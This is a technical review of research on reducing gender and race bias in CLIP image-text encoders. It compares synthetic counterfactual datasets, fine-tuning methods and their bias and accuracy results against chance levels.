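To score a model, the team averaged the text vectors of an occupation's neutral captions, such as "A doctor" and "A photo of a doctor", and ranked all the generated images of that occupation. They set K to the number of groups. The table gives the mean MaxSkew on the held-out occupations before and after fine-tuning.

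| Attributes varied | CLIP | ALIP | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender (K = 12) | 1.02 → 0.77 | 1.40 → 1.16 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| Physical characteristic and gender (K = 10) | 0.87 → 0.71 | 1.28 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
| Physical characteristic and race (K = 30) | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.55 → 1.13 | 1.12 → 0.97 |

All nine scores fell, by 12% to 27%. Intel says in its publicity that training on the dataset reduces bias by 20% on average. That figure is the mean of these nine reductions, so it applies only to generated images.

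### Comparing the scores with chance

CLIP's race-gender score before fine-tuning, 1.02, is exactly what 12 images drawn at random from 12 equally common groups would score on average. Howard and colleagues do not make this comparison and describe all six models as significantly skewed. The same calculation gives a chance average of about 0.98 for 10 images from 10 groups. For 30 images from 30 groups, it gives about 1.23 if the gallery is very large, or 1.10 if each occupation has only five sets, which is close to the average for that part of the dataset. CLIP and FLAVA therefore started near or below chance on all three kinds of set. ALIP started well above chance on all three, so its scores show bias.

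The NDKL scores suggest the same. The team calculated them over the top 144 race-gender images, for which a random ranking would score about 0.35. CLIP and FLAVA both averaged 0.34 across occupations, while ALIP scored 0.58 and SLIP, LaCLIP and OpenCLIP scored between 0.71 and 0.77. The images can clearly reveal bias in some models, but these averages show none in CLIP beyond what chance would produce.

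After fine-tuning, CLIP's MaxSkew was 0.77, well below chance. With about 30 test occupations, luck would typically shift the average by only about 0.05. Some occupations may have so few images that their chance level is lower, but this cannot explain the drop, because CLIP ranked the same images before and after fine-tuning.

A more likely explanation is that whole counterfactual sets now appear together in the results. If the scene affects the model's score more than the person does, all 12 versions of the best-matching scene will rank next to each other. The top 12 results would then contain each group exactly once, and MaxSkew would be zero.

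The paper does not report how many of the top results came from the same set, so this explanation is untested, but it fits how the team retrieved images. All the sets for an occupation are ranked together, and there are at least 50 race-gender sets per occupation on average. Even before fine-tuning, CLIP and FLAVA had zero skew on several occupations. A random draw of 12 images from a large gallery would have zero skew about once in 19,000 tries. An occupation with only one surviving set would automatically have zero skew for every model, but SLIP had no occupations with zero skew.

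So a score equal to chance does not show that CLIP was originally unbiased. Retrieving whole sets lowers the score and bias raises it, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. The fall to 0.77 suggests that the person now matters less relative to the scene. The model may have become less sensitive to the person, as intended, or more sensitive to differences between generated scenes. The second change would bring little benefit on real photographs, which do not come in matched sets. Testing with only one random image from each set would help to distinguish the two explanations.

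Later work by three of the same researchers also produced scores far below chance. Madasu and colleagues report a race MaxSkew of 0.04 (converted from hundredths) for one version of CLIP on SocialCounterfactuals. With K = 12 and six races, a random draw would score about 0.65, while a complete set, with two images of each race, would score zero. But their gender score, with K = 4, is also 0.04, compared with 0.29 for chance. Retrieving images from the same set does not by itself explain the gender score, so they may have set up the search differently.

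Howard and colleagues also report a signed score for gender, because MaxSkew does not show the direction of a bias. Zero means equal numbers of men and women, and a positive value means more men. On the race-gender test, CLIP went from −0.19 to 0.13, ALIP from 0.15 to 0.20 and FLAVA from −0.05 to 0.10. All three scores shifted towards men, and ALIP and FLAVA ended further from balance. Opposite biases in different occupations cancel in this average, so individual occupations may still have become more balanced. But a lower MaxSkew across 12 groups does not guarantee better overall gender balance.

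### Results on real photographs

The team took the CLIP model fine-tuned on race-gender sets and tested it on two collections of photographs of real people. Its MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA. The paper reports reductions of 15% and 12%, but the VisoGender figures give a reduction of about 19%.

These results are better evidence of reduced bias than the synthetic scores, because the model was tested on photographs unlike its training images and could not benefit from matched sets. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the paper does not give K for either test. For gender, a random ranking of a large balanced gallery would score about 0.19 with K = 12 but only 0.025 with K = 1,000. The fine-tuned model's 0.219 on VisoGender could therefore be close to chance if K was small, with most of the measurable bias gone, but if K was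 large, most of the bias would remain. VisoGender has only about 30 images for each of its 23 occupations, and the team reports no repeated training runs or error ranges, so some of the change could be noise.

Howard and colleagues note that both versions of CLIP score much lower on these photographs than on SocialCounterfactuals, and conclude that their dataset reveals more bias. But a test with 12 groups and K = 12 produces high scores by chance alone. Madasu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested CLIP on SocialCounterfactuals and FairFace. The ViT-B/32 version had a gender MaxSkew of 0.41 on FairFace, ten times its score on the generated images, although K also differed greatly (900 compared with 4). *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that CLIP's accuracy at recognising gender differed between men and women by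 14.43 points on real photographs but by only 0.46 points on the generated images.

Howard and colleagues took their race categories from FairFace, with one Asian group instead of two, but did not test their fine-tuned models on it. They say no real-photograph dataset existed for measuring the combined race-gender biases they studied. FairFace shows no occupations, but it labels every face by both race and gender, so they could have used it to check whether neutral occupation queries favoured particular combinations. PATA also has both labels. Without such a test, the evidence that fine-tuning reduces combined race-gender bias comes only from generated images.

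### The loss of accuracy

Fine-tuning made CLIP worse at recognising objects. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.25% to 55.38%, and it also lost accuracy on three smaller tests.

| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.25% | 55.38% |
| Caltech256 | 83.43% | 79.72% |
| CIFAR100 | 64.17% | 61.46% |
| CIFAR10 | 88.80% | 86.72% |
| Flickr30K, right caption ranked first | 67.1% | 69.2% |
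| Flickr30K, right photograph ranked first | 69.4% | 67.3% |

On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, the fine-tuned model was better at finding the caption for a photograph but worse at finding the photograph for a caption. When the right answer only had to appear in the top five or ten, the scores changed by about a point at most.

Howard and colleagues call these losses minor and similar in size to those from earlier debiasing methods. One such method, CLIP-clip, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version by nearly four points, but another, CABIN, lowered it by only 0.3. The team did not tune the training to protect accuracy and suggests that mixing in real images might help.

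The loss of accuracy also makes the fairness gain harder to interpret, because a model can become less skewed by losing information. The better caption retrieval suggests that fine-tuning did not make the model worse at everything. But the experiment has no control in which CLIP trains on a similar number of generated images that are not in matched sets, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the counterfactual design rather than from brief training on any similar images.

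### CLIP as the judge of its own data

The team used CLIP to choose the images, then tested and retrained CLIP on them. The attribute filter keeps a race-gender set only if CLIP correctly classifies the gender of all 12 people and the race of most of them. It therefore tends to remove sets containing people whom CLIP misclassifies, such as a short-haired woman it labels a man. If CLIP also shows more bias on images of such people, tests on the dataset will underestimate that bias, and the dataset will contain few examples for correcting it.

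This probably helps explain the tiny gender gap that Sirotkin and colleagues found on these images. They tested a different version of CLIP, but a filter that requires a perfect score on gender should still lead to high accuracy for both genders. The filter might also make CLIP look better in comparisons with other models, although FLAVA, which wasn't used in the filtering, had similarly low bias scores.

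The filters keep or discard whole sets, so they cannot upset the balance between the 12 groups, but they can change which occupations, scenes and kinds of face remain. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found similar effects in a common way of building training data, in which developers keep a web image only if CLIP scores it as similar enough to its caption. This filtering excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it favoured Western countries. The same groups may not be affected here, because web images with unreliable captions differ from images generated to order. But Intel's first filter also used a CLIP similarity threshold, and it removed far more sets than the other two combined.

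Howard and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with CLIP may introduce bias, but say that nobody could check 5.4 million images by hand and that the attribute filter made the images more accurate. They also argue that the benefit of training must outweigh any bias from the filter, because training reduced bias in other models such as FLAVA, even on real photographs. The gain in image accuracy is clear, but the paper does not support the argument about training. It reports FLAVA's improvement only on generated images that had passed the CLIP filters, and CLIP is the only model it tests on photographs. Labelling a random sample of the rejected sets by hand would show more directly what the filters removed and whether the people in those images looked different from those in the sets that passed.

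## The Harvard and Adobe experiment: CLIP tested on FairFace

In *They're All Doctors*, Abdel Magid and colleagues at Harvard University and Adobe Research fine-tuned CLIP on entirely synthetic images and captions, then measured its bias on FairFace and PATA. The experiment is the most direct test of whether the gains from generated images hold on real photographs, and it includes the FairFace evaluation that Howard and colleagues left out.

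The team focused on professions because it thought other biased searches were easier to fix. A search engine can block slurs or shorten "stupid person" to "person", but neither approach works for "pilot", and users rarely specify "Asian male pilot".

### How the team made the images

The team first used LLaMA 70B, a large language model, to write one-sentence scenes from about 270 professions. Each scene had to describe the job's tools and surroundings without mentioning names, race or gender. A clean-up step removed any remaining gendered words and pronouns. This gave about 8,300 captions, such as "An architect reviewing blueprints in a bright office."

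SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, produced three base images for each caption. The team had noticed that a generator might favour one gender when prompted for a "CEO", but did so much less when prompted for a "male CEO" or "female CEO". So it added a random description of the person to every prompt, drawn from 24 nationalities, three age bands, three skin colours, four body types and a range of hairstyles.

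The team then used another generator, SDXL 1.0, to replace the person in each base image by inpainting. It redrew the masked hair, face and limbs four times, each time as a new person. Three base images per caption and four people per base image gave about 100,000 images. The team also made a set of about the same size for concepts other than professions.

During training, CLIP saw only the neutral captions, never the descriptions of the people.

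The sets are less strictly balanced than those in SocialCounterfactuals, which contain each combination of race and gender exactly once. Here each new person's features are random, so the groups balance across the whole dataset but not within each scene. If men and women are equally likely, about one scene in eight will show four people of the same gender.

The published procedure has no step for removing bad images. This avoids letting CLIP select its own training data, but it lets mistakes through. In one example, the mask missed the person's hair, which then appeared on all the new people. In another, the caption described a doctor vaccinating a patient, but the mask covered only the patient, so the doctor never changed. The team does not estimate how common these mistakes are.

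The generator also tended to give women earrings, even though the team had prompted it to avoid jewellery. Abdel Magid and colleagues consider this a minor flaw. They want CLIP to learn that whatever lies inside the mask is irrelevant to the profession, and earrings do little harm if women in every profession wear them. They also considered blurring or masking people in the photographs that CLIP searches, but decided against it because such images would differ too much from CLIP's training data.

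### Pulling versions of a scene together

The team fine-tuned CLIP with its ordinary contrastive loss and added a second loss that compares images only with other images. For two versions i and j of the same scene, with image vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, this counterfactual loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The sum covers every other image in the batch. The loss is small when the two versions are closer to each other than to pictures of other scenes. Because the versions differ mainly in the person, the model can lower the loss by making its image vectors depend less on the person and more on the clothes, tools and background. The total loss is a weighted sum:

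$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \beta_0 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}$$

Each batch contained 1,536 images, three for each of 512 captions. Training ran for up to 30 epochs, with early stopping, whereas Howard and colleagues trained for one.

### Blending the old and new models

Fine-tuning can make a model forget much of what it learned earlier. To limit this, the team borrowed a technique called WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models:

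$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If a parameter was 0.8 in the original model and 0.6 after fine-tuning, α = 0.5 gives 0.7. Setting α to 0 restores the original CLIP, and setting it to 1 gives the fully fine-tuned model. Averaging can work here because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the original, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. The blended model is the same size as the original and takes no longer to run. A developer can try different values of α without more training.

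### Results on FairFace

The main results use α = 0.5. Before testing, the team removed photographs of people labelled under 19 and rebalanced the rest by race and gender. The rebalancing corrects for the surplus of men in FairFace, which would otherwise raise the chance level for gender.

The team tested two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The two image encoders have about the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 divides each picture into 196 patches instead of 49, so it captures finer detail. The table shows both models' scores before and after fine-tuning and blending. The chance levels assume that the top 1,000 images come from a large gallery with seven racial groups.

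| Groups compared | MaxSkew, ViT-B/32 | MaxSkew, ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew by chance | NDKL, ViT-B/32 | NDKL, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.41 → 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.10 |
| Gender | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| Race and gender together | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.66 → 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.18 |

All twelve scores improved. For ViT-B/16, the favoured gender's share of the top results fell from about 65% to 57%. The most over-represented racial group's share fell from about 22% to 18%, where an equal share would be 14%. The combined race-gender score also fell by more than a third. SocialCounterfactuals lacked this evidence from real photographs. Fine-tuning removed slightly more than half of ViT-B/16's skew above the chance level on all three comparisons, and about 40% of ViT-B/32's.

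Abdel Magid and colleagues report in their abstract that bias scores fell by 40–66%. That range is close to the table's results for ViT-B/16 on FairFace, where scores fell by 38–67%. For ViT-B/32 on FairFace they fell by 27–50%, and on PATA neither model's scores fell by more than 28%.

The team does not list the queries behind these averages. Its examples are professions that also appear in the training captions, whereas Howard and colleagues held out a fifth of their occupations for testing. The FairFace result is therefore good evidence that the improvement carries over to new images, but not that it carries over to new professions. The team also reports no repeated training runs or error ranges.

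### Results on PATA

The test on PATA could reveal whether the improvement extends from cropped faces to whole scenes. The gains look much smaller there.

| Score | Groups compared | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew | Race | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.43 |
| MaxSkew | Gender | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MaxSkew | Race and gender together | 0.81 → 0.70 | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.72 |
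| NDKL | Race | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.52 |
| NDKL | Gender | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.17 |
| NDKL | Race and gender together | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.89 |

The chance levels assume that each search returned 24 photographs (K = 24) and that PATA has five equally common racial groups. The team does not state K with its main PATA results, but it uses K = 24 in a later comparison on PATA, where the best settings produce the same race MaxSkew of 0.39.

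If that assumption is right, the original CLIP had little measurable bias on PATA. All six of ViT-B/16's starting scores were within about 0.06 of chance. Race NDKL barely changed, but it had almost no room to fall. A search that returns so few images is a weak test of whether the method works on whole scenes. ViT-B/32 had the most room to improve on race MaxSkew, and that score fell to about chance. Some final scores are slightly below chance, perhaps because of PATA's small size or noise.

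The team also used a measure that does not depend on a cut-off. For each profession, it compared CLIP's average similarity scores for photographs of women and of men. Across the 20 most biased professions, which included waiter, plumber and flight attendant, the mean gap fell from 0.0145 to 0.00645, or about 55%. This is evidence that gender bias on scenes fell, but it probably overstates the reduction, because professions picked for their extreme scores tend to look less extreme after any change to the model. The gap would also shrink if fine-tuning moved all the similarity scores closer together, even if the order of the search results stayed the same.

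### The cost in accuracy

At α = 0.5, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 61% for ViT-B/16 and from 63% to 55% for ViT-B/32. In the Flickr search test, ViT-B/16 ranked the right photograph in the top five for 86% of captions, the same as before, while ViT-B/32 fell from 83% to 82%. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the performance as similar to the original's, which is accurate for Flickr but not for ImageNet.

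The kind of images in the training data may explain the difference. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, saw the opposite pattern when they balanced the web data used to train CLIP-like models. Balancing removed some examples containing people, and the models became better at classifying images but worse at retrieval. Few ImageNet images show people, but more than 40% of those in COCO, a common retrieval test, do. Fine-tuning on pictures of people at work should therefore improve retrieval and worsen classification.

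Lower values of α avoid much of the loss in accuracy. Bias falls steadily as α rises, but accuracy first improves slightly and then declines. In the team's plots, ImageNet accuracy rises as α goes from 0 to 0.2, and Flickr retrieval rises between 0.05 and 0.45. A developer who needs to keep ImageNet accuracy could choose α = 0.2 and accept a smaller reduction in bias. The detailed bias and accuracy tables cover only α = 0.5, so a fair description of the method's benefit has to include the accuracy loss of seven or eight points.

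That loss is large compared with those of some other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on without changing CLIP's parameters. It cut ViT-B/16's race MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.528 to 0.353, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%. That is a 33% reduction in raw MaxSkew, compared with 39% for the counterfactual images. The add-on also cut race MaxSkew on UTKFace, a dataset it was not trained on, from 0.575 to 0.378.

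But the add-on was trained on labelled FairFace photographs, so its FairFace test used the same kind of images as its training. The test was harder for the Harvard and Adobe models, which were fine-tuned on generated scenes, without any FairFace photographs, and then tested on cropped photographs of faces. Their method also suits developers who can't use photographs of real people. For a developer who already has labelled photographs, the add-on looks like the better choice, at least for searches of cropped faces.

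### Which part of the method reduces the bias?

To see how much data the method needs, the team varied the number of profession images and tested ViT-B/16 on FairFace.

| Profession images | Race MaxSkew | Gender MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 25,000 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 75,000 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The first 25,000 images account for about two-thirds of the total reduction in each score. The gender score then stays flat until it drops at 100,000. That drop could be an effect of more data, but a single run at each size can't rule out chance.

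Every fine-tuned model in this comparison also trained on the full set of about 100,000 non-profession images. The team reports no run with those images alone, so part of the drop from 0.41 to 0.30 may not come from the pictures of people at work. Using four versions of a scene per caption in each batch, instead of two, helped a little, lowering race MaxSkew from 0.26 to 0.24 and gender MaxSkew from 0.15 to 0.12.

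The counterfactual loss seems to contribute little. Fine-tuning with CLIP's ordinary loss alone gave a race MaxSkew of 0.41 on PATA, compared with 0.46 for the original model. Adding the counterfactual loss at equal weight lowered the score to 0.39, and other weightings gave scores between 0.39 and 0.42. All these scores are close to what a random ranking would get, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise.

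The team also reports MinSkew, the skew of the most under-represented group. Scores closer to zero are better. MinSkew was −0.75 with the ordinary loss alone and −0.72 with equal weights, but between −0.78 and −0.87 with the other combinations. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the counterfactual loss leaves the text encoder with too little training, since that loss involves only images. This does not explain why MinSkew also worsened to −0.86 when the counterfactual loss had half the weight of the ordinary one. The simplest reading is that most of the improvement comes from the new images and their shared neutral captions. FairFace would have been a better test of this, because the original model's bias there was well above chance, but the team did not report the comparison on that dataset.

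The experiment lacks two controls. One would fine-tune CLIP on the same number of generated images without balancing the people in them. If bias fell by a similar amount, the improvement would come from something other than balance, such as more training on detailed descriptions of work. The other would use an equal number of real photographs, balanced by race and gender within each profession. Without it, it is unclear whether matched synthetic images work better than balanced real photographs or are only easier to obtain.

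*CLIP the Bias* comes closest to filling the second gap, although it balances training data on a far larger scale. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote an algorithm that selects about 90% of a web dataset so that perceived gender no longer correlates with occupation. They trained more than 150 models, most on a billion image-text pairs each, and switched some between the original and balanced data partway through training.

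A general tendency to prefer "man" or "woman" as a label for unrelated pictures depended mostly on the last data the model saw, so a short final stage of balanced training could fix it. Links between gender and particular occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The team concludes that fine-tuning is less effective against these links and recommends balancing the data from the start.

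This seems hard to reconcile with the Harvard and Adobe result, where comparatively brief fine-tuning halved gender MaxSkew. One possible explanation is that a much larger share of the synthetic data is useful for this purpose. Most web images have nothing to do with occupations, so even a balanced dataset contains relatively few useful examples. Half of the Harvard and Adobe images show people at work, and each scene appears with several different people. If this explanation is right, a small set of equally well-chosen photographs might also work. The missing control would test this.

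In the DeepMind study, balancing real data from the start reduced bias modestly without lowering accuracy. The team trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples and had it choose between a random man and a random woman for each occupation. For the most biased occupation on FairFace, the gap between how often it chose men and women fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points, which means it chose one gender about 65% of the time instead of about 69%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. This bias measure differs from MaxSkew, so the sizes of the two improvements aren't directly comparable.

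### Did the model simply lose information?

ImageNet accuracy fell, so the model may have become less biased only by losing information. The counterfactual loss makes this more plausible because it directly rewards the model for ignoring differences between people.

The recall figures for PATA are the best evidence that the model had not just become worse at everything. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the descriptions that come with PATA to measure how reliably the model matched photographs to the right scene. Overall accuracy rose from 81% to 85%, and recall rose for all ten combinations of race and gender. The two lowest-scoring groups were Indian women, whose recall rose from 82% to 87%, and Black men, whose recall rose from 82% to 86%. The difference between the best and worst groups narrowed from eight points to six. The steady Flickr score is further evidence that the model had not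 become worse overall.

The loss seems to be selective. CLIP became better at recognising scenes with people in them but worse at distinguishing the 1,000 categories in ImageNet. That tradeoff might suit a company that searches pictures of people at work, but probably not one that uses the same model to sort products or animals.

Neither PATA recall nor the Flickr test shows whether CLIP can still recognise personal characteristics when needed. Someone who searches for "a female pilot" needs the model to distinguish women from men, but the fine-tuning rewards it for giving both the same vector. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their own models for this side effect by having them label people in FairFace and two other datasets as "man" or "woman". They found no statistically significant change after balancing the data. The Harvard and Adobe team reports no similar test, although it would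 need only the labels already in FairFace.

### Newer encoders

The CLIP models in this experiment date from 2021, and no one appears to have published a replication of the fine-tuning on a newer encoder. Many debiasing researchers still use the same models. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-B/16 and a larger CLIP model, and measures MaxSkew on FairFace. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses both versions that Abdel Magid and colleagues used. In one of its tests of age bias, ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. MaxSkew fell from 0.421 to 0.151 on UTKFace, but only from 0.657 to 0.641 on FairFace, so a method that reduces bias on one set of real faces may not do so on another.

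More recent encoders differ from CLIP in ways that could change the result. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Google models whose developers filtered the training data with the methods from *CLIP the Bias*. The ViT-B/16 version reaches 78.2% on ImageNet, ten points above the original CLIP. One of the larger versions scores 7.3% on a measure of the tendency to associate unrelated objects with one gender, down from 35.5% in the previous generation. That measure does not cover associations between gender and occupation, and the new models also differ from the old ones in other ways. But an encoder that starts with less bias would have less to gain from counterfactual images and could still lose accuracy.

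A newer or larger model is not necessarily less biased. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. One test was recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare and models often misclassify them. Across all the encoders, larger models tended to have better worst-group accuracy. But in comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse in 16 of 26 cases. The amount and quality of training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did. Two current encoders with similar ImageNet scores could therefore start with very different levels of bias, so a replication would need to cover several model families trained on different data.

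## Editing only faces and skin in real photographs: the Pinpoint experiment

The Harvard and Adobe images come entirely from generators. In December 2024 Sirotkin and colleagues tried a narrower edit, called Pinpoint, on real photographs from the web. They redrew only the visible skin, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and left the clothes, hair and background unchanged.

The Pinpoint paper notes that generators drawing a whole image often change more than they should. Its examples from SocialCounterfactuals include a shirtless man where the prompt asked for a tattooed person, and a black-and-white picture where it asked for an old person. Editing the same photograph twice also avoids the visual confounding that led Howard and colleagues to generate whole images.

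A halfway option is to replace the whole person in a real photograph. In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023), Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt captioned photographs automatically, swapped words such as "man", and had Stable Diffusion redraw the person to fit the new caption. Training on the edited images reduced bias in some models but didn't remove it, and sometimes made their image vectors less useful. Sirotkin and colleagues object that redrawing the whole person lets the generator add stereotyped clothing.

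### How Pinpoint edits a photograph

One segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to people, and another marks skin. Pinpoint edits the area where the two overlap. (The printed formula uses the union symbol, which would select the whole person, but the text describes an overlap.) The team trained its own skin model because a general-purpose tool marked the entire person when prompted with "skin".

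An inpainting model called BrushNet then fills the marked area. It receives the photograph, the mask and the prompt "A photo of a man" or "A photo of a woman". The team kept the prompt this short because extra words can trigger stereotypes.

Finally, Pinpoint uses a word list to match the caption to the gender of the edited face. "Actress with a beautiful smile" becomes "actor with a beautiful smile" for the male version, while a caption that names no gender stays the same. The Harvard and Adobe captions were always neutral, but many Pinpoint captions are gendered, so CLIP still learns whom to call a man or a woman and isn't pushed to ignore gender altogether.

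The photographs come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. About 2.13 million were still online, and the segmentation model found people in 606,041 of them. Two edits of each gave 1,212,082 images.

The team measured realism with FID, the distance between the features of two sets of images, so a lower score means a closer match. Compared with the real photographs, Pinpoint images scored 17, COCO-Counterfactuals 39 and SocialCounterfactuals 55. Much of Pinpoint's advantage arises because most of each image is taken from a real photograph in the comparison set.

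The team also trained small CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, replacing none, half or all of the photographs of people with their edited pairs. Replacing all of them raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.63% to 16.42% for one type of image encoder and from 12.67% to 13.04% for another. The edits evidently did not reduce accuracy, but two images replaced each photograph, so the small gains may come from the extra data. When generated pictures replaced the whole collection, including images without people, accuracy fell from 16.59% to 10.57%.

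### Testing CLIP on real and edited images

Before any fine-tuning, the team checked whether edited images expose the same biases as real ones. It tested a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a larger dataset in the same family as LAION-400M. One test measured gender recall, the share of men or women whose gender the model labels correctly.

The other was self-similarity, which Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, had applied to CLIP. It is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of all pairs of images in a group G of n images:

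$$s(G) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

A high score means the model represents the group's members as similar to one another. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as a sign that the model's representations reflect what the group has in common, such as being women, more than individual differences. The bias measure is the difference in this score between groups.

| Test images | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall gap (points) | Self-similarity gap |
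|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39% | 92.82% | 14.43 | 0.071 |
| Pinpoint | 92.25% | 97.22% | 4.97 | 0.067 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 99.46% | 99.92% | 0.46 | 0.019 |

Both synthetic tests understated the gap in recall. A developer who used only SocialCounterfactuals would conclude that this model recognises men and women equally well. Pinpoint showed only about a third of the real gap, so Sirotkin and colleagues' claim that it closely reproduces the results on real photographs holds for self-similarity but not for recall.

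The synthetic images were probably too easy. For SocialCounterfactuals, the likely reason is the CLIP filter that Howard and colleagues applied. Pinpoint has no such filter, but it gives everyone in a picture the same gender. This removes mixed-gender groups, for which the correct label may be unclear.

However, a lower score on matched images is not always an error. Smith and colleagues argue that scores on real photographs partly measure the photographs themselves. They built a search method that ranks photographs only by counting words in their captions, with gendered words removed, so it cannot use gender directly. On COCO photographs balanced by gender, its MaxSkew over the top 25 results was 0.25, almost the same as CLIP's 0.24. Random ranking scored 0.14, and the extra skew comes from the scenes in which men and women appear. But this explains search results better than gender recall,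 because labelling a man as a woman is a mistake whatever the background.

Other comparisons suggest that synthetic tests don't always understate bias. *VIGNETTE* (2025) asked five models to choose people for various roles, and for most groups the choices on generated images closely matched those on PATA photographs. The main mismatches were in a few cases, such as one model's choices for cooking. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP preferred "a photo of a person" to a label that also named the person's race 51% of the time on generated White faces, between the 33% and 54% found on two other face collections.

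Edits confined to the face can also expose clear bias, though the result depends on the question as well as the images. Chen and colleagues showed five recent models two versions of the same photograph. The models tended to choose the man when asked who earned more, and the woman when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

### Ten mixes of real and edited images

The team then fine-tuned the same CLIP model for 30 epochs on ten mixes of real and edited images. They used four measures to evaluate the results, including self-similarity on FairFace and gender recall on a set of photographs that the paper does not name.

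*Person preference* is the share of a group's photographs for which CLIP scores "a photo of a person" above a caption that names the person's gender. If the model represents men as the default and women as a special case, the share will be higher for men. Wolfe and Caliskan found this pattern on FairFace, where OpenAI's CLIP scored the neutral caption higher for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Sirotkin and colleagues used MORPH, a collection of adult face photographs.

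*Equality of opportunity* requires the model to recognise, say, male and female doctors at the same rate. The team tested six occupations or roles in FACET. The table's last column gives the average absolute gap in recall across the six, calculated from the paper's supplementary results.

In the table, "from men" means the team made the images by editing photographs of men. Each pair of scores gives men first, then women.

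| Images of women | Images of men | ImageNet | Self-similarity | Person preference | Gender recall | Mean FACET gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | 70.20% | 0.45; 0.48 | 0.73; 0.05 | 98.59%; 98.42% | 5.9 |
| Real | None | 69.98% | 0.48; 0.52 | 0.81; 0.03 | 96.06%; 100% | 4.3 |
| None | Real | 70.12% | 0.49; 0.51 | 0.44; 0.37 | 99.64%; 92.11% | 5.1 |
| Real | Real | 69.98% | 0.49; 0.53 | 0.39; 0.09 | 98.91%; 97.37% | 6.4 |
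| Real | Edited, from women | 69.14% | 0.53; 0.53 | 1.00; 0.85 | 81.13%; 100% | 3.9 |
| Real | Edited, from men | 69.61% | 0.53; 0.55 | 0.99; 0.22 | 88.09%; 100% | 5.3 |
| Edited, from men | Real | 69.18% | 0.51; 0.54 | 0.99; 0.98 | 96.91%; 96.84% | 4.5 |
| Edited, from women | Real | 69.51% | 0.53; 0.55 | 0.84; 0.96 | 92.37%; 99.62% | 4.8 |
| Real and all edited | Real and all edited | 63.27% | 0.39; 0.39 | 0.03; 0.07 | 97.12%; 91.18% | 6.5 |
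| Edited, from men | Edited, from women | 67.69% | 0.58; 0.59 | 0.98; 0.73 | 29.52%; 98.29% | 3.0 |
| Edited, from women | Edited, from men | 68.47% | 0.59; 0.55 | 0.98; 0.19 | 95.66%; 99.08% | 5.7 |

The best all-round result came from fine-tuning on real photographs of men together with images of women edited from photographs of men. Person preference became almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.98, and gender recall stayed high for both men and women. ImageNet accuracy fell by only one point, compared with seven or eight for the Harvard and Adobe fine-tuning. However, the self-similarity gap stayed at 0.03.

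In other cases, the measures conflict. Training on all the real and edited images made self-similarity equal and brought person preference within 0.04, but produced the largest average gap on FACET and cut ImageNet accuracy by seven points. This was the largest mix, so the model may have taken more training steps and drifted further from its starting point. Training only on gender-swapped images gave the smallest gap on FACET, but the model labelled about 70% of men as women.

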